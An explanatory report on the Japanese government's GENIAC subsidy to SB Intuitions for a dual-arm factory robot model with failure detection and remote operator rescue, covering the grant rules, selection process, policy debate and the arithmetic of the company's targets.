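# Japan's GENIAC grant to SB Intuitions for a factory robot model and remote assistance system

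## What was selected, and the ideas needed to follow it

On 9 September 2026 SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, announced that a Japanese government programme had selected its plan for two-armed factory robots. The programme, GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), has subsidised the development of AI models in Japan since February 2024. The robots are meant to pack boxes, wrap goods in cushioning and handle cables beside mass-production lines.

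SB Intuitions' *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026) gives the project's full title in Japanese, which translates roughly as "Development of a Failure-Predicting, High-Speed VLA Foundation Model and a Remote Cooperative Operation System for Dual-Arm Robots That Take Over Mass-Production Line Processes in Manufacturing". A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs robot movements. SB Intuitions wants to make such a model faster through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which software improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the outcome. It also plans a system that detects when a task is about to fail and stops the robot, so that a person elsewhere can take over and put the robot back to work. The company has partners and numerical targets for the project, but the announcement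 contains no measurements from a working system.

### GENIAC, from language models to robots

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets GENIAC's policy, and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public research-funding agency, runs the calls and pays the subsidies. METI started the programme because Japanese companies had trouble securing enough computing power to train foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses. According to METI's *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024), the ministry used an existing NEDO programme for post-5G communications systems. The grant for packing robots therefore still carries that programme's name.

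According to MLex's *Japanese AI startups chosen by METI to develop domestic generative AI* (2024), five start-ups and two research institutions won support in the first round to develop a domestic large language model, and METI set aside 8.4 billion yen (then about $57 million) for their computing costs.

At a February 2026 briefing for applicants, recorded in NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), officials presented "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, factories and driverless vehicles, as the next goal. They argued that it needs models able to handle many kinds of data besides language. GENIAC now has two strands for robot models: one for self-driving vehicles, which METI dates from June 2026, and one for general-purpose robots, which it dates from October. GENIAC also continues its older work on models for particular fields, so it has not abandoned language. SB Intuitions' project belongs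 to the general-purpose strand and is one of 13 in NEDO's *実施予定先一覧*, the list of recipients.

### SB Intuitions

SB Intuitions, founded in March 2023, is wholly owned by the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank Corp., according to SB Intuitions' *Company Information*. Its main product is Sarashina, a family of language models specialised in Japanese. The largest has 460 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during training. A much lighter version, Sarashina mini, went on sale to businesses in November 2025, after a trial with about 20,000 SoftBank employees (SoftBank, 2025). SB Intuitions has also released a model that handles both images and text. A VLA model usually starts from a model of this kind, though the September announcement does not name the one that the robot work will use.

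According to NEDO's summary of the project, SB Intuitions formed its robotics team in December 2025, only nine months before the award. The summary credits the team with an autonomous demonstration on difficult tasks and a dataset of about 2,000 hours, but gives no success rate or speed for the demonstration. The team is new, but the chief executive, Yoshihisa Ijiri, led the development of image-based measuring and inspection equipment for factories at Omron, a maker of industrial automation, before moving to the internet company LINE in 2021.

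Ijiri took over in February 2026 from Hironobu Tamba. Tamba left to concentrate on a larger role at SoftBank, according to SB Intuitions' *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026). He now heads Noetra, a separate company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Noetra is building a very large general model of text, images, video and sound that others could use as a base for physical AI, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. The SB Intuitions project is much narrower and aims to build a working robot system for a few kinds of factory job.

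### Why soft objects are hard for conventional robots

A conventional industrial robot repeats fixed motions. An engineer guides the arm through a series of positions, or programs them on a computer, and the controller replays them precisely for as long as the line makes the same product. This works because a jig, a holder shaped to fit the part, puts every part in the same place at the same angle, so the arm can grip it without measuring its position. Highlanders, a robot company that won support in the same GENIAC round, notes in its project summary that each new product or process requires teaching the robot again and adjusting the jigs.

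A camera removes some of this inflexibility if the part is rigid. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, describe exactly where a metal bracket lies, and software can measure them and shift the stored motion to match. A cable needs many more numbers. Even a crude model of it as a chain of 20 stiff links takes 44, the original six plus two for each of the 19 joints, because each joint can bend in two directions. Many of the links may be hidden under others. Lifting one end also drags and twists the rest, so a grip that was right at the start may be wrong a second later. Cushioning sheets add another difficulty because they spring back when the gripper opens.

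SoftBank (2026), reporting joint work with the robot maker Yaskawa Electric, gives much the same explanation for string, cloth and bags. Conventional control assumes an object's shape and position are fixed in advance, but these objects sag and tangle and have to be gripped in a different place each time. The companies' example is the wire harness, a bundle of cables that carries power and signals inside a car or machine. SoftBank's *AI Data Center GPU Cloud Supports the Learning Loop for Physical AI* notes that an engineer can hardly specify the right gripping point for a harness in advance. A jig doesn't solve this, because the harness would have to be straightened before it went in, and straightening it is most of the work.

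### How a VLA model produces movement

A VLA model replaces the stored motion with one it computes from the current camera images. VLA models are the main kind of robot foundation model, which developers train on many robot tasks and then adapt to a particular one. In these robots, the VLA model is the policy, the part of the software that chooses the next movement from sensor data.

Suppose a robot is told to put a cable in a box. The software gathers the robot's current joint angles and the latest images, typically from a camera above the workspace and one on each wrist. A vision-language model then converts the images and the instruction into long lists of numbers. Developers have already trained this model on large amounts of images and text, so the lists contain information about where the cable and the box are in the images. They use such a model because this earlier training often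 lets the robot respond correctly to a cable whose colour or thickness never appeared in any robot data.

The action part of the model takes these numbers and outputs a short sequence of target positions for the joints and grippers. Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers per moment. At 50 moments a second, a one-second sequence contains 700 numbers. The robot's ordinary controller turns the targets into motor commands and can also enforce limits on speed and force. After the arms have carried out some or all of the sequence, the software takes new images and computes the next sequence. This cycle repeats many times a minute.

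Computing a whole sequence at once makes the movement smoother and gives a large network time to run, but it delays the robot's reactions. If the cable slips just after the cameras take their images, the arms continue the old sequence until the next one is ready. SoftBank (2026) argues that these models are becoming too large for a robot's own computer, and that running them in the cloud adds delays of varying length.

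Many recent models produce the sequence by a method known as flow matching. Hanai (花井, 2026), in *フィジカルAIに関する取組みとVLAの評価*, a talk from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, credits π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, with setting this trend. During training, developers take a recorded movement sequence *A*, mix it with random noise *ε* to get

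*A*<sub>τ</sub> = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*, with τ between 0 and 1,

and train the network to output *A* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. In use, the action part begins with pure noise and takes a handful of small steps in the directions that the network gives. The point of this detour is that a task often has several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reached around the left side of a box and half around the right, a network that simply predicted the average would send the arm into the box. Flow matching ends at one of the two routes.

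### Learning from demonstrations

The recorded movements come from people. In imitation learning, a person performs the task through the robot, and the developer trains the policy to reproduce what that person did. The Japanese robot maker FANUC describes the procedure for two arms that fold a T-shirt. An operator moves a "leader" robot by hand and a "follower" robot copies the motion, while cameras on the grippers and around the workspace record it. Staff label the recordings with an instruction such as "fold the clothes", and then use them to train an existing VLA model. In mathematical terms, training adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π to make the sum of

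log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>t</sub>, ℓ)

over all recorded moments *t* as large as possible, where *o*<sub>t</sub> is what the sensors recorded, ℓ is the instruction and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the movement the person made next.

Developers usually do this in two stages. They pretrain the model on a broad collection of tasks, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of demonstrations of the one task they care about. Hanai puts the data behind π0 at about 10,000 hours and that of another company, Generalist AI, at 270,000. For fine-tuning, *ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み* (Domae [堂前], 2026) reports a case with 1,100 demonstrations, about six hours in all. A small dataset may be enough to get a robot working on a new task, but Hanai warns that fine-tuning generally makes a model lose some of its earlier knowledge, and asks how much of its safe behaviour it keeps.

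Packing usually takes two hands, one to hold a bag open and the other to fill it, but most public robot data shows a single arm at work. Im, Jeong and colleagues (2025) note in *TwinVLA* that adapting a VLA model to two-armed tasks therefore typically takes a lot of extra two-armed data. To reduce this need, they join two copies of a model trained for one arm.

Imitation also teaches the robot the speed of the demonstrations. The training formula above has no term for time. It scores a policy by how closely its output matches the recorded movement at every moment, so a policy that did the same job correctly in half the time would score worse than one that copied the recording. The recordings are slow because a person operating a pair of robot arms usually feels little of what the grippers touch, and so approaches a cable cautiously, pauses, and corrects the grip. The policy copies the slow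 movements and pauses along with the skill. Playing the movements back faster helps only up to a point, because a cable swings and slips differently at higher speed and the demonstrations contain no examples of that.

The other weakness appears when the robot meets a situation that the demonstrations do not cover. Skilled operators rarely drop a cable or crumple a sheet, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small error can then leave the cable in a position unlike any in the data, where the policy is more likely to err again. As a rough worst-case estimate, if a policy errs with a small probability *p* at each of *T* decisions and never recovers, an error at decision *t* spoils the *T* − *t* decisions after it. This adds up to about *pT*²/2 spoiled decisions over the whole task, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples their number.

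Changes around the robot can have the same effect. Hanai says that a slightly shifted camera, different lighting or a different background can alter a policy's performance, and that nobody can yet list all such factors or tell how much each one matters. Developers also cannot find the weak spots by checking single predictions against recordings, because a correct movement at one moment does not guarantee that the whole run will succeed. Conditions are easier to keep steady in a factory than in a warehouse, and far easier than in a home. But there is little evidence from factories, and Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), who surveyed robot foundation models with industrial use in mind, found that critical study of how well they suit industry was still missing.

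Slow movement and sudden failures both cost money on a production line. SB Intuitions names them as the faults of present VLA models in its summary for NEDO, and warns that a failure can stop the line or damage equipment. Developers commonly respond by collecting more demonstrations until almost nothing is unfamiliar to the model. SB Intuitions calls this a "capital game", in which developers keep adding data in pursuit of a 100% success rate, and considers it a poor fit for factories that want robots to be cheap to install. It proposes to accept that the model will sometimes fail and have a person handle unfamiliar cases remotely.

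## The government's call for robot models and its conditions

SB Intuitions applied under a call for proposals that NEDO opened on 18 May 2026 and closed at noon on 16 June. *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領* (2026), NEDO's rulebook for applicants, sets a total budget of about 24 billion yen for all the winners. NEDO pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two thirds of a smaller company's or university's. Eligible costs include machinery, wages and computing.

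Joint research with universities and public research institutes gets better terms, because NEDO covers all of it. The grant *G* therefore works out as

*G* = *rC* + *U*,

where *U* is the cost of that joint research, *C* is the recipient's other eligible costs and *r* is its subsidy rate. A large company that spent 1 billion yen on its own work and 100 million on research with a university would receive 600 million and pay 500 million itself.

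NEDO set no ceiling on a single grant, except that a project lasting more than a year can normally receive at most 10 billion yen in its first year. An equal split would give each of the 13 winning projects about 1.85 billion yen, but the actual amounts may differ widely. NEDO's list of winners does not give the grant amount, subsidy rate or duration of any project, including SB Intuitions'. The rate depends on whether a company legally counts as a small or medium-sized business. Applicants had to declare this on the cover of the proposal form, but NEDO publishes only summaries of the proposals.

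NEDO's rules allow it to disclose grant amounts to people who ask. Each winner also enters its budget and project period in e-Rad, the government's research database. NEDO treats those entries as information due for release under Japan's disclosure law.

Projects normally run for one year from October 2026. An applicant could ask for up to three years if it planned to build its own computing centre, or if it planned to develop a new multi-purpose robot and open a new site in Japan for collecting data. To build a computing centre, a company must show that this is better than renting from a cloud provider, have already arranged the site and processors, and publish what it learns about building and running the system. To develop a robot, it must itself design the main modules for movement, handling and sensing. It must also keep the data site open for three years after the project ends and give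 other developers fair access.

The first grant decision covers no more than 12 months, even for a three-year project. After about a year, NEDO holds a "stage gate" review to decide whether to continue.

### What the winners owe in return

NEDO requires every winner to put a robot with its new model into the kind of place where customers would use it, and to find out how well it performs and over what range of work. For this test, the winner needs a partner that can decide whether to adopt the result, such as a manufacturer, a major supplier or the company that would use the robot. NEDO recommended that the partner join the application, but its list names only SB Intuitions for this project.

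This condition makes it harder to spend public money on a laboratory demonstration that no customer wants. But NEDO sets no minimum success rate or minimum length for the trial. Applicants propose their own performance targets, such as a percentage of the best existing system's score, and reviewers judge whether the targets are ambitious enough.

The winners must also pass results to two other national projects. One belongs to AIRoA (AI Robot Association), a Japanese body that pools robot data and is building a shared robot foundation model. The other is FRONTia, in which Noetra is building its general model for physical AI. At the May briefing for applicants, METI said it hopes to receive results such as recordings from robots at work, feedback on AIRoA's model, and lists of tasks with the speed, accuracy and safety that the robots achieved on each.

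In one of these examples, which is directly relevant to SB Intuitions' plan, METI wants to know what mix of fixed programming, VLA models and remote human control makes business sense. As an illustration, METI assigns 20% of tasks to fixed programs, 60% to a VLA model and 20% to remote operators. It gives no data to support this split. If the split were accurate and remote tasks took as long as the others, one operator could serve at most five continuously working robots.

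The recipient owns the patents and other results of its work and later agrees with METI and NEDO on exactly what it will share, so it could share little of commercial value. If they consider it necessary, METI and NEDO can also tell recipients which existing model to build on and which models to use to generate artificial training data.

Robots from foreign companies require extra safeguards because officials worry that a hidden function could send factory data abroad. An applicant that buys complete foreign robots must explain how it will prevent this, but one that buys foreign parts and assembles the robot itself does not have to. METI's example combines a closed network, firewalls, a scan for undeclared radio transmissions and a block on Chinese cloud services. In that example, the user also repairs the robots itself and scraps any it cannot repair.

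For five years after the project, recipients report to NEDO each year on their progress towards a commercial product. If the work makes money, NEDO can ask them to repay part or all of the grant.

### How METI and NEDO chose the winners

METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau screened the proposals, NEDO reviewed them again with outside experts, and an internal NEDO committee made the final choice. NEDO planned to choose the winners in early September and make the formal grant decisions in early October, so SB Intuitions announced its selection before NEDO was due to commit the money.

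Reviewers marked some criteria as pass or fail. The main product had to be a robot foundation model, which ruled out projects that built only a language model or software that controls no hardware. Applicants also had to respect other people's data and intellectual property and secure any foreign robots. Those asking for more than a year had to meet the extra conditions.

The remaining criteria received points:

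- how new the idea is and what advantage it has over existing or competing technology;
- whether the numerical targets are challenging for the money requested, and achievable;
- whether the schedule is realistic and the applicant has worked out how much computing, how much data and how many robots it needs;
- whether the team has enough experience;
- whether the applicant plans to publish its results in papers, technical blogs or talks;
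- whether a suitable partner, a large enough market and a clear target for cutting carbon emissions support the path to use.

METI's table of criteria gives no weights. Companies could also earn extra points for promising to raise wages, or for being officially certified as good employers of women, parents or young people.

The experience criterion probably suited SB Intuitions because it covers work with foundation models and large numbers of processors, and does not mention robots. A developer of large language models could therefore score well even with a new robotics team.

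None of the published selection criteria covers the physical safety of people near the robots. METI lists safety among the results it hopes winners will report afterwards, and the government plans to consider a certification scheme as part of its wider robot strategy. The omission from the criteria is surprising because SB Intuitions' plan depends on a robot recognising its own failures and stopping in time.

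Five outside experts met on 27 July 2026, according to NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）採択審査委員会委員一覧* (2026). Yoshio Tanaka of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) chaired the panel. The other members were Kensuke Harada of Osaka University, 荒井謙 of the chip company NVIDIA, 瀬川友史 of the consultancy PwC, and Tetsuya Ogata, a Waseda University professor who also chairs AIRoA.

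Several of these employers have a stake in the field. AIRoA will receive results from the winners, AIST is a partner in FRONTia, and NVIDIA sells processors for training AI models. NEDO asked reviewers to check for conflicts of interest beforehand and barred them from using the proposals for anything other than the review. It keeps the deliberations secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much these ties affected the selection.

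### Why this is also decarbonisation money

The "GX" in the call's title stands for green transformation, Japan's policy of cutting carbon emissions while the economy grows. The government finances GX support partly through special bonds, and METI applies the rules for that money to the robot projects. In January, METI (2026) announced a related GENIAC call for industrial datasets. That call also has a GX track, and its winners must make their data available to the developers of FRONTia.

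Applicants for the robot grants had to show that their work would save energy, both by using automation to reduce waste and idle machinery in factories and by reducing the electricity robots use per task. In METI's template, applicants estimate the yearly carbon saving at one partner company and multiply it by the number of companies they expect to adopt the system, so the total depends heavily on a sales forecast for a product that does not yet exist.

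The GX rules also contain a financial test, under which the state supports only projects that private companies could not justify alone. Applicants had to report the net present value (NPV) of the project, which compares its cost today with the money it should earn later:

NPV = −*I* + Σ<sub>t</sub> *F*<sub>t</sub> / (1 + *k*)<sup>t</sup>

Here *I* is the initial investment, *F*<sub>t</sub> is the net cash the project brings in during year *t*, and *k* is the yearly return the company requires. A grant lowers how much the company must invest. The case for support is clearest when the NPV is negative without the grant and positive with it. Applicants also reported the payback period and the internal rate of return, which is the value of *k* that makes the NPV zero.

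To illustrate the test, METI showed applicants a hypothetical project for a picking and stacking robot. The grant raises the project's return from 5.1% to 9.2%, above the company's minimum of 8%. It also shortens the payback period from over 20 years to 13 and raises the net present value from about -400 million yen to about 300 million yen. These figures are not a guide to what a factory robot earns. METI's explanation of them refers to feed-in tariffs and electricity sales, so officials seem to have adapted it from a form for power plants.

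Under these rules, an applicant must persuade reviewers that the robot has a large market, yet is too poor an investment for a private company. Both can be true of an early technology, because years of testing delay the income. But the applicant supplies the forecasts, and a slightly lower sales estimate makes the project look more deserving of public money.

The test also concerns the project's return, so the wealth of a parent company such as SoftBank does not alone determine the result. SB Intuitions had formed its robotics team five months before this call opened, which suggests that at least some of the work would have gone ahead without the grant. The grant may still have expanded the work or sped it up.

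Recipients must also make climate commitments. Large emitters have to set a 2030 target for their emissions in Japan and report their progress with outside verification, while companies that emitted less than 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in fiscal 2022 can submit other measures instead. NEDO could exempt an important and feasible project from the GX condition and fund it under a general track if it found the carbon case unconvincing. Its list of winners does not identify which recipients were funded this way.

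### The strategy and the earlier robot call

The call implemented the AI Robotics Strategy, which a conference of government ministries completed in March 2026. The ministries expect the world market for AI robots to reach about 60 trillion yen in 2040. They want Japan to win more than 30% of it, worth 20 trillion yen, and to become the third major supplier, alongside the United States and China. According to METI, Japanese companies hold about 70% of today's market for industrial robots, but the new market also includes care, construction, shops and other settings where robots are still rare.

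In the past, the government mostly paid for development first and encouraged customers to buy afterwards. Its new strategy supports makers and users together. Robot models need recordings from real workplaces, but few workplaces will install robots until the models are good. Officials hope that early installations will produce the data for better models, which will persuade more companies to buy.

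The ministries chose 16 fields, including manufacturing. Slides from MAFF, Japan's agriculture ministry, show a longer list that adds food production and medicine. For the near term, the strategy favours fairly simple jobs such as inspection, transport, cleaning and stacking goods. It puts work that needs dexterous fingers in a later group, from about 2030, because the technical and cost barriers are higher. Packing a box is close to the simpler jobs, but handling a loose cable looks more like the dexterous work. SB Intuitions is therefore attempting some tasks earlier than the government expects them to be practical.

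NEDO had left factory robots out of an earlier call, which ran from 20 February to 23 March 2026, because the strategy was not ready. NEDO's *「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）」の公募要領* (2026) restricted that round to vehicles, drones, ships and similar machines that use public roads, waterways or other shared infrastructure. On 14 May, METI announced two winning projects in *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026). One went to the self-driving company Turing, according to Washinmura's *Turing Selected for Research and Development of Robot Foundational Models (GENIAC)* (2026).

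| | February–March call | May–June call |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Vehicles, drones, ships and similar | Open to factory robots, humanoids and others |
| Budget | About 20 billion yen | About 24 billion yen |
| Winning projects | 2 | 13 |
| Grounds for up to three years | Own computing centre | Own computing centre, or new robot and data site |
| Longest first grant decision | 24 months | 12 months |
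| Review of longer projects | About halfway | After about one year |
| Carbon and financial tests | No | Yes |

The subsidy rates were the same in both calls, but in the later one NEDO spread a similar budget over many more projects and gave itself an earlier chance to stop the longer ones. That seems sensible when nobody yet knows which kinds of robot will sell, but it leaves each project with less money to collect data and train models.

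### FRONTia

METI committed 387.3 billion yen to FRONTia, about 16 times the budget of the robot call, and plans to add more after the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). The project will last five years, with a first model as early as fiscal 2026 and an improved one each year after that.

Noetra leads work on the main model and planned a team of about 100 engineers and researchers for the first year. AIST leads longer-term research on subjects such as continuous learning, vision and robots. One of its groups plans a VLA model for robots that work alongside people. Developers of robots for particular jobs could eventually build on these models instead of starting from a foreign one.

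SB Intuitions has unusually close ties to FRONTia. Its former chief executive heads Noetra, and its current one, Ijiri, also takes part. According to METI's *Event Report* (2026), Ijiri presented Noetra's development plan at a workshop on 17 July. Ijiri also directs AIST's research area for vision and 3D. These links should make it easier to pass on results from the factory robots, and may give SB Intuitions earlier knowledge of the national model than other winners have.

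NEDO has rules against paying twice for the same work and against giving researchers more money than they have time to use. It can reject a project or reduce its grant for either reason, and it considers how much of their working time researchers have promised to each project. There is no sign that SB Intuitions broke these rules, and a general model and a packing robot are different products. But because some of the same people work on both, NEDO needs to keep the two budgets separate.

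NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」採択審査委員会委員一覧* (2026) lists Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, as a member of the FRONTia review panel. No member of the robot project's review panel came from a safety body, although the robots will move heavy arms in factories.

### The dispute over the subsidies

One objection to Japan's spending is that it is too small to change the outcome. METI warns that companies from the car and chip industries, mainly in the United States and China, are entering robotics with huge amounts of capital. The difference already shows in data. SB Intuitions has less than 1% as many hours of robot recordings as Generalist AI, and a grant of one or two billion yen would not close that gap.

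FRONTia has more money but faces a related objection. In NEDO slides at the February briefing, METI set the national model a modest first goal of roughly matching the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should finance something that a company can download. METI answers that manufacturers need a model they can safely train on confidential factory data. But a company can also keep control of its data by running an open foreign model on its own computers. The case for a domestic model rests more on the fear that foreign developers will stop releasing good models, or will fall behind on the kinds of data that factories need.

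The record of earlier GENIAC rounds does not settle the argument. The programme has continued to grow, and METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced its fourth round of support for computing in June. At FRONTia's launch in July, NEDO's chairman, Tamotsu Saito, pointed to progress in computing, skills, datasets and practical use. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, also saw progress but conceded that Japan still struggled to compete with the most advanced models. METI's *Event Report* (2026) gives no sales or market share figures to support either man's account of progress. Matsuo's concession is somewhat more credible because he supports the policy and was speaking at an event meant to promote it.

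Supporters answer that Japan has a better chance with robots than it had with chatbots. The text for training language models was largely available on the internet, so American and Japanese companies could collect it equally easily. Recordings of skilled factory work are not widely available online, and Japan has many factories that could supply them. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made this argument at the launch and forecast 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI, including chips, by fiscal 2040. METI aims to have 10 million robots at work in the country by then. The government also argues that a shrinking population leaves employers short of workers and that dependence on foreign technology is a security risk.

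Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was not a neutral speaker at the launch. He told the audience that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital", and announced that NVIDIA would supply a complete AI platform for the national infrastructure. A Japanese model that runs on American processors would make Japan less dependent on foreign models, but Japan would still depend on foreign hardware.

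The better economic argument for the robot grants is that one company's lessons can help others. The first company to put a VLA model on a packing line pays for all the mistakes, while its competitors can learn from them for free. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to start, and a subsidy can overcome this. The argument holds only if the lessons reach other companies, so the case for public funding depends more on the duty to share results than on the size of the grants. An honest account of which tasks failed and how often a person had to step in could save other manufacturers a lot of money, even if the subsidised robot never sold.

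SB Intuitions addresses the problem of scale by paying for remote operators instead of ever more training data. This saves no money if the robot stops too often or takes too long to restart.

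## SB Intuitions' plan: tasks, partners, targets and timetable

SB Intuitions' plan covers boxing, cushioning and wire-harness handling. NEDO's summary of the project describes the harness work as *torimawashi*, which means arranging or routing cables. This could cover anything from laying a harness in a tray to threading it through a product, and the summary gives no further detail. Threading requires much more precision, because the cable has to follow a set path and reach its connector, whereas a cable in a tray can lie a few centimetres out of place without harm.

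The company uses a value function, a learned estimate of how well a task will turn out from the current situation, to address both slow movement and sudden failures. The value function continuously scores the robot's progress while the VLA model runs. If the score drops too low, the robot stops and waits for a remote operator. SB Intuitions expects one operator to look after several lines.

SB Intuitions plans to use the value function first in reinforcement learning, to help teach the robot faster movements, and then as the failure monitor. Reusing it saves effort, but the monitor may then miss failures caused by the value function's own errors. If the value function wrongly gives a high score to a hasty way of gripping a cable, training will push the robot towards that grip, and the monitor will keep scoring it highly while the cable slips. SB Intuitions' own announcement describes the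 monitor a little differently, as a dedicated model with its own algorithm, and the company has not explained how the two descriptions fit together. A separately trained monitor would be less likely to make the same errors.

### The partners

SB Intuitions is the only recipient of the grant, but NEDO's summary names four partners that do not appear in the September announcement. Qibitech, Oki Electric Industry (OKI) and NSK work under contract to SB Intuitions. The University of Tokyo does joint research, though the summary does not identify the laboratory or the research subject.

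Qibitech runs HATS, the service through which operators will rescue stopped robots. It has 38 employees and sales of 162 million yen, according to Saitama Prefecture's *ロボット関連技術PRカード*, a profile card for robot suppliers. It has worked on more than 100 robot projects since 2011, and several of its engineers come from a robotics laboratory at the University of Tokyo. In a 2021 test reported by drone.jp, a HATS operator freed a wheeled disinfecting robot that had stopped at an obstacle in an office corridor, a much easier task than untangling a cable with two arms.

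OKI makes electronic equipment such as cash machines, and NSK makes bearings. Each will provide a working mass-production line for the trials. SB Intuitions has not said which tasks will be tried at which factory or how many robots will be used, though it would be natural to try harnesses at OKI and packing at NSK. Both companies could adopt the result, as NEDO requires of test partners. But they are taking part as contractors, so their participation is weaker evidence of demand than an order would be.

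In October 2025, NSK announced that it held more than a third of the voting rights in RT Corporation, a Japanese developer of humanoids and other robots that work alongside people (*Strategic Investment in AI Robotic Company, RT Corporation*, 2025). The investment may make NSK a better judge of SB Intuitions' system, and it also gives NSK an alternative if the system disappoints.

SB Intuitions has not yet chosen a robot and lists the choice of hardware for real sites among its tasks from October 2026 onwards. The arms and grippers set an upper limit on speed. A policy trained on one pair of arms also usually needs more training before it works well on another, so a late choice could make the recordings the company has already made less useful.

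### Ten thousand hours of recordings

The robotics team built its dataset of about 2,000 hours between December 2025 and roughly June 2026. Under the grant, SB Intuitions plans to collect about 10,000 hours of manufacturing-related data. It has not said whether the first 2,000 hours count towards that total. One recording station running eight hours a day, 240 days a year, would produce 1,920 hours. Collecting 10,000 hours in a year would take a little over five such stations, or more than ten if staff spent half of each shift resetting objects and fixing equipment.

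Some recordings will come from robots and the rest from handheld cameras. In the usual handheld method, a person does the task using a gripper with a camera on it, and software works out the hand's path from the images. This costs less because it needs no robot arms. The person can also feel the cable through the gripper and so tends to work faster than someone steering a robot, which should help a project that aims for speed. But people can move in ways that a robot's joints cannot follow, and the camera does not record what a robot's motors would have to do.

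Hanai (2026) arranges robot training data in a pyramid. Real recordings of the target task are at the top, followed by other robot recordings, recordings of people with sensors, simulated data and material from the internet. The lower levels are easier to expand but match the robot's own situation less closely, so an hour from a handheld camera is probably worth less than an hour from a robot doing the same job. SB Intuitions has not published how its 10,000 hours are split among these types of data, so the mix could vary considerably.

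The company also plans to develop a way of selecting the best recordings. Removing clumsy recordings can improve a policy trained by imitation without any new data. But the failure monitor's value function learns to recognize problems, such as dropped cables, largely from failed attempts. SB Intuitions will probably have to keep the bad recordings for the monitor and leave them out when it trains the robot to imitate.

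By Hanai's figures, 10,000 hours would equal the data behind π0 and a tenth of AIRoA's collection. That is a lot for a company that wants to escape the "capital game" of ever more data, but SB Intuitions would collect it once and use it at every site. The company expects to save money later, at each new factory, on new recordings and on the engineering work of adapting the system.

SB Intuitions promises to cut the data needed at a new site "substantially", but doesn't say how many hours a site needs now or what reduction it is aiming for. The commercial argument depends on this figure more than on the completion rate. A system that reached 95% completion after a week of recording would attract many factories, but if it needed six months at every site, it would have the same cost problem as the approach it is meant to replace.

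### What the targets require

SB Intuitions has set three numerical targets, all of them for a laboratory copy of the factory site:

- the whole system, including remote help, completes at least 95% of tasks;
- the model alone completes at least 80%;
- throughput, the number of tasks finished per unit of time, is at least 50% of a human worker's.

Suppose the model only just meets its own target. In 100 attempts it succeeds at 80 and would fail at 20. The system has to complete 95, so remote help must save 15 of those 20 failures, or 75%. In general, if *m* is the model's completion rate and *S* is the system's, remote help must save a share

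*r* = (*S* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

of the tasks that the model would have failed. The burden shrinks quickly as the model improves. A model that completed 90% alone would leave ten failures, and the operators would need to save only five.

A task is saved only if the robot stops in time and the operator then succeeds. Timing matters because an operator can do little about a torn sheet or a cable that has already fallen to the floor. If the robot stops in time for a share *d* of the coming failures, and operators rescue a share *q* of the tasks it stops, then *r* = *dq*. If operators rescued nine out of ten stopped tasks, the robot would need to catch at least 83% of failures. If it caught only 75%, operators would have to rescue every task it stopped.

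A more cautious robot would catch more failures but also interrupt more tasks that were going well. These false alarms need not lower the completion rate, since the operator can look at the images and tell the robot to continue. A system could therefore reach 95% by calling for help constantly. SB Intuitions has published no limit on stops or on operators' working time, so only the throughput target discourages this, and only if the company counts the robot's waiting time.

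An example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a worker packs a box in 30 seconds. To reach half the worker's throughput, the system must average one finished box a minute, so it has 5,700 seconds to finish 95 boxes. If that takes 100 attempts, 15 of which need a rescue, the robot has 57 seconds per attempt before subtracting rescue time. If each rescue holds up the robot for one minute, 48 seconds remain per attempt. If each takes three minutes, 30 seconds remain, and the robot has to move as fast as the worker to achieve half the worker's output. False alarms and the five unrescued failures would reduce the time further.

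A robot with half the throughput of a person can still be useful, because it produces as much in two shifts as a person does in one. It is less useful beside a line that runs at human pace, where goods would pile up unless the factory installed two robots or slowed the line.

The meaning of 95% also depends on what counts as a task, which SB Intuitions has not defined. If packing one box takes five steps that must all succeed, the system needs a success rate of about 99% on each step to complete 95% of boxes. If the company counted each step as a task, a 95% success rate would mean completing only about 77% of boxes.

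### From the laboratory to OKI's and NSK's lines

None of these numbers applies to the real factories. At OKI and NSK, SB Intuitions aims to show that the whole process is technically feasible, from the robot working alone to stopping and being rescued remotely. It has published no completion rate, speed or trial length for this demonstration, and a handful of successful cycles could arguably meet the goal. Under its conditions, NEDO requires SB Intuitions to measure performance there, but the company has not committed to any particular result.

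It makes sense to test against the numerical targets in a laboratory, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts, some of which fail, and a manufacturer is unlikely to let a robot practise on goods it has to ship. Engineers can also repeat the same test after each change to the model. But a copy of a workstation reproduces only the conditions its builders thought to include. It may not include a new batch of stiffer cable, or a trolley left in front of a camera. If the completion rate fell from 95% in the laboratory to 85% on the line, the failure rate would triple.

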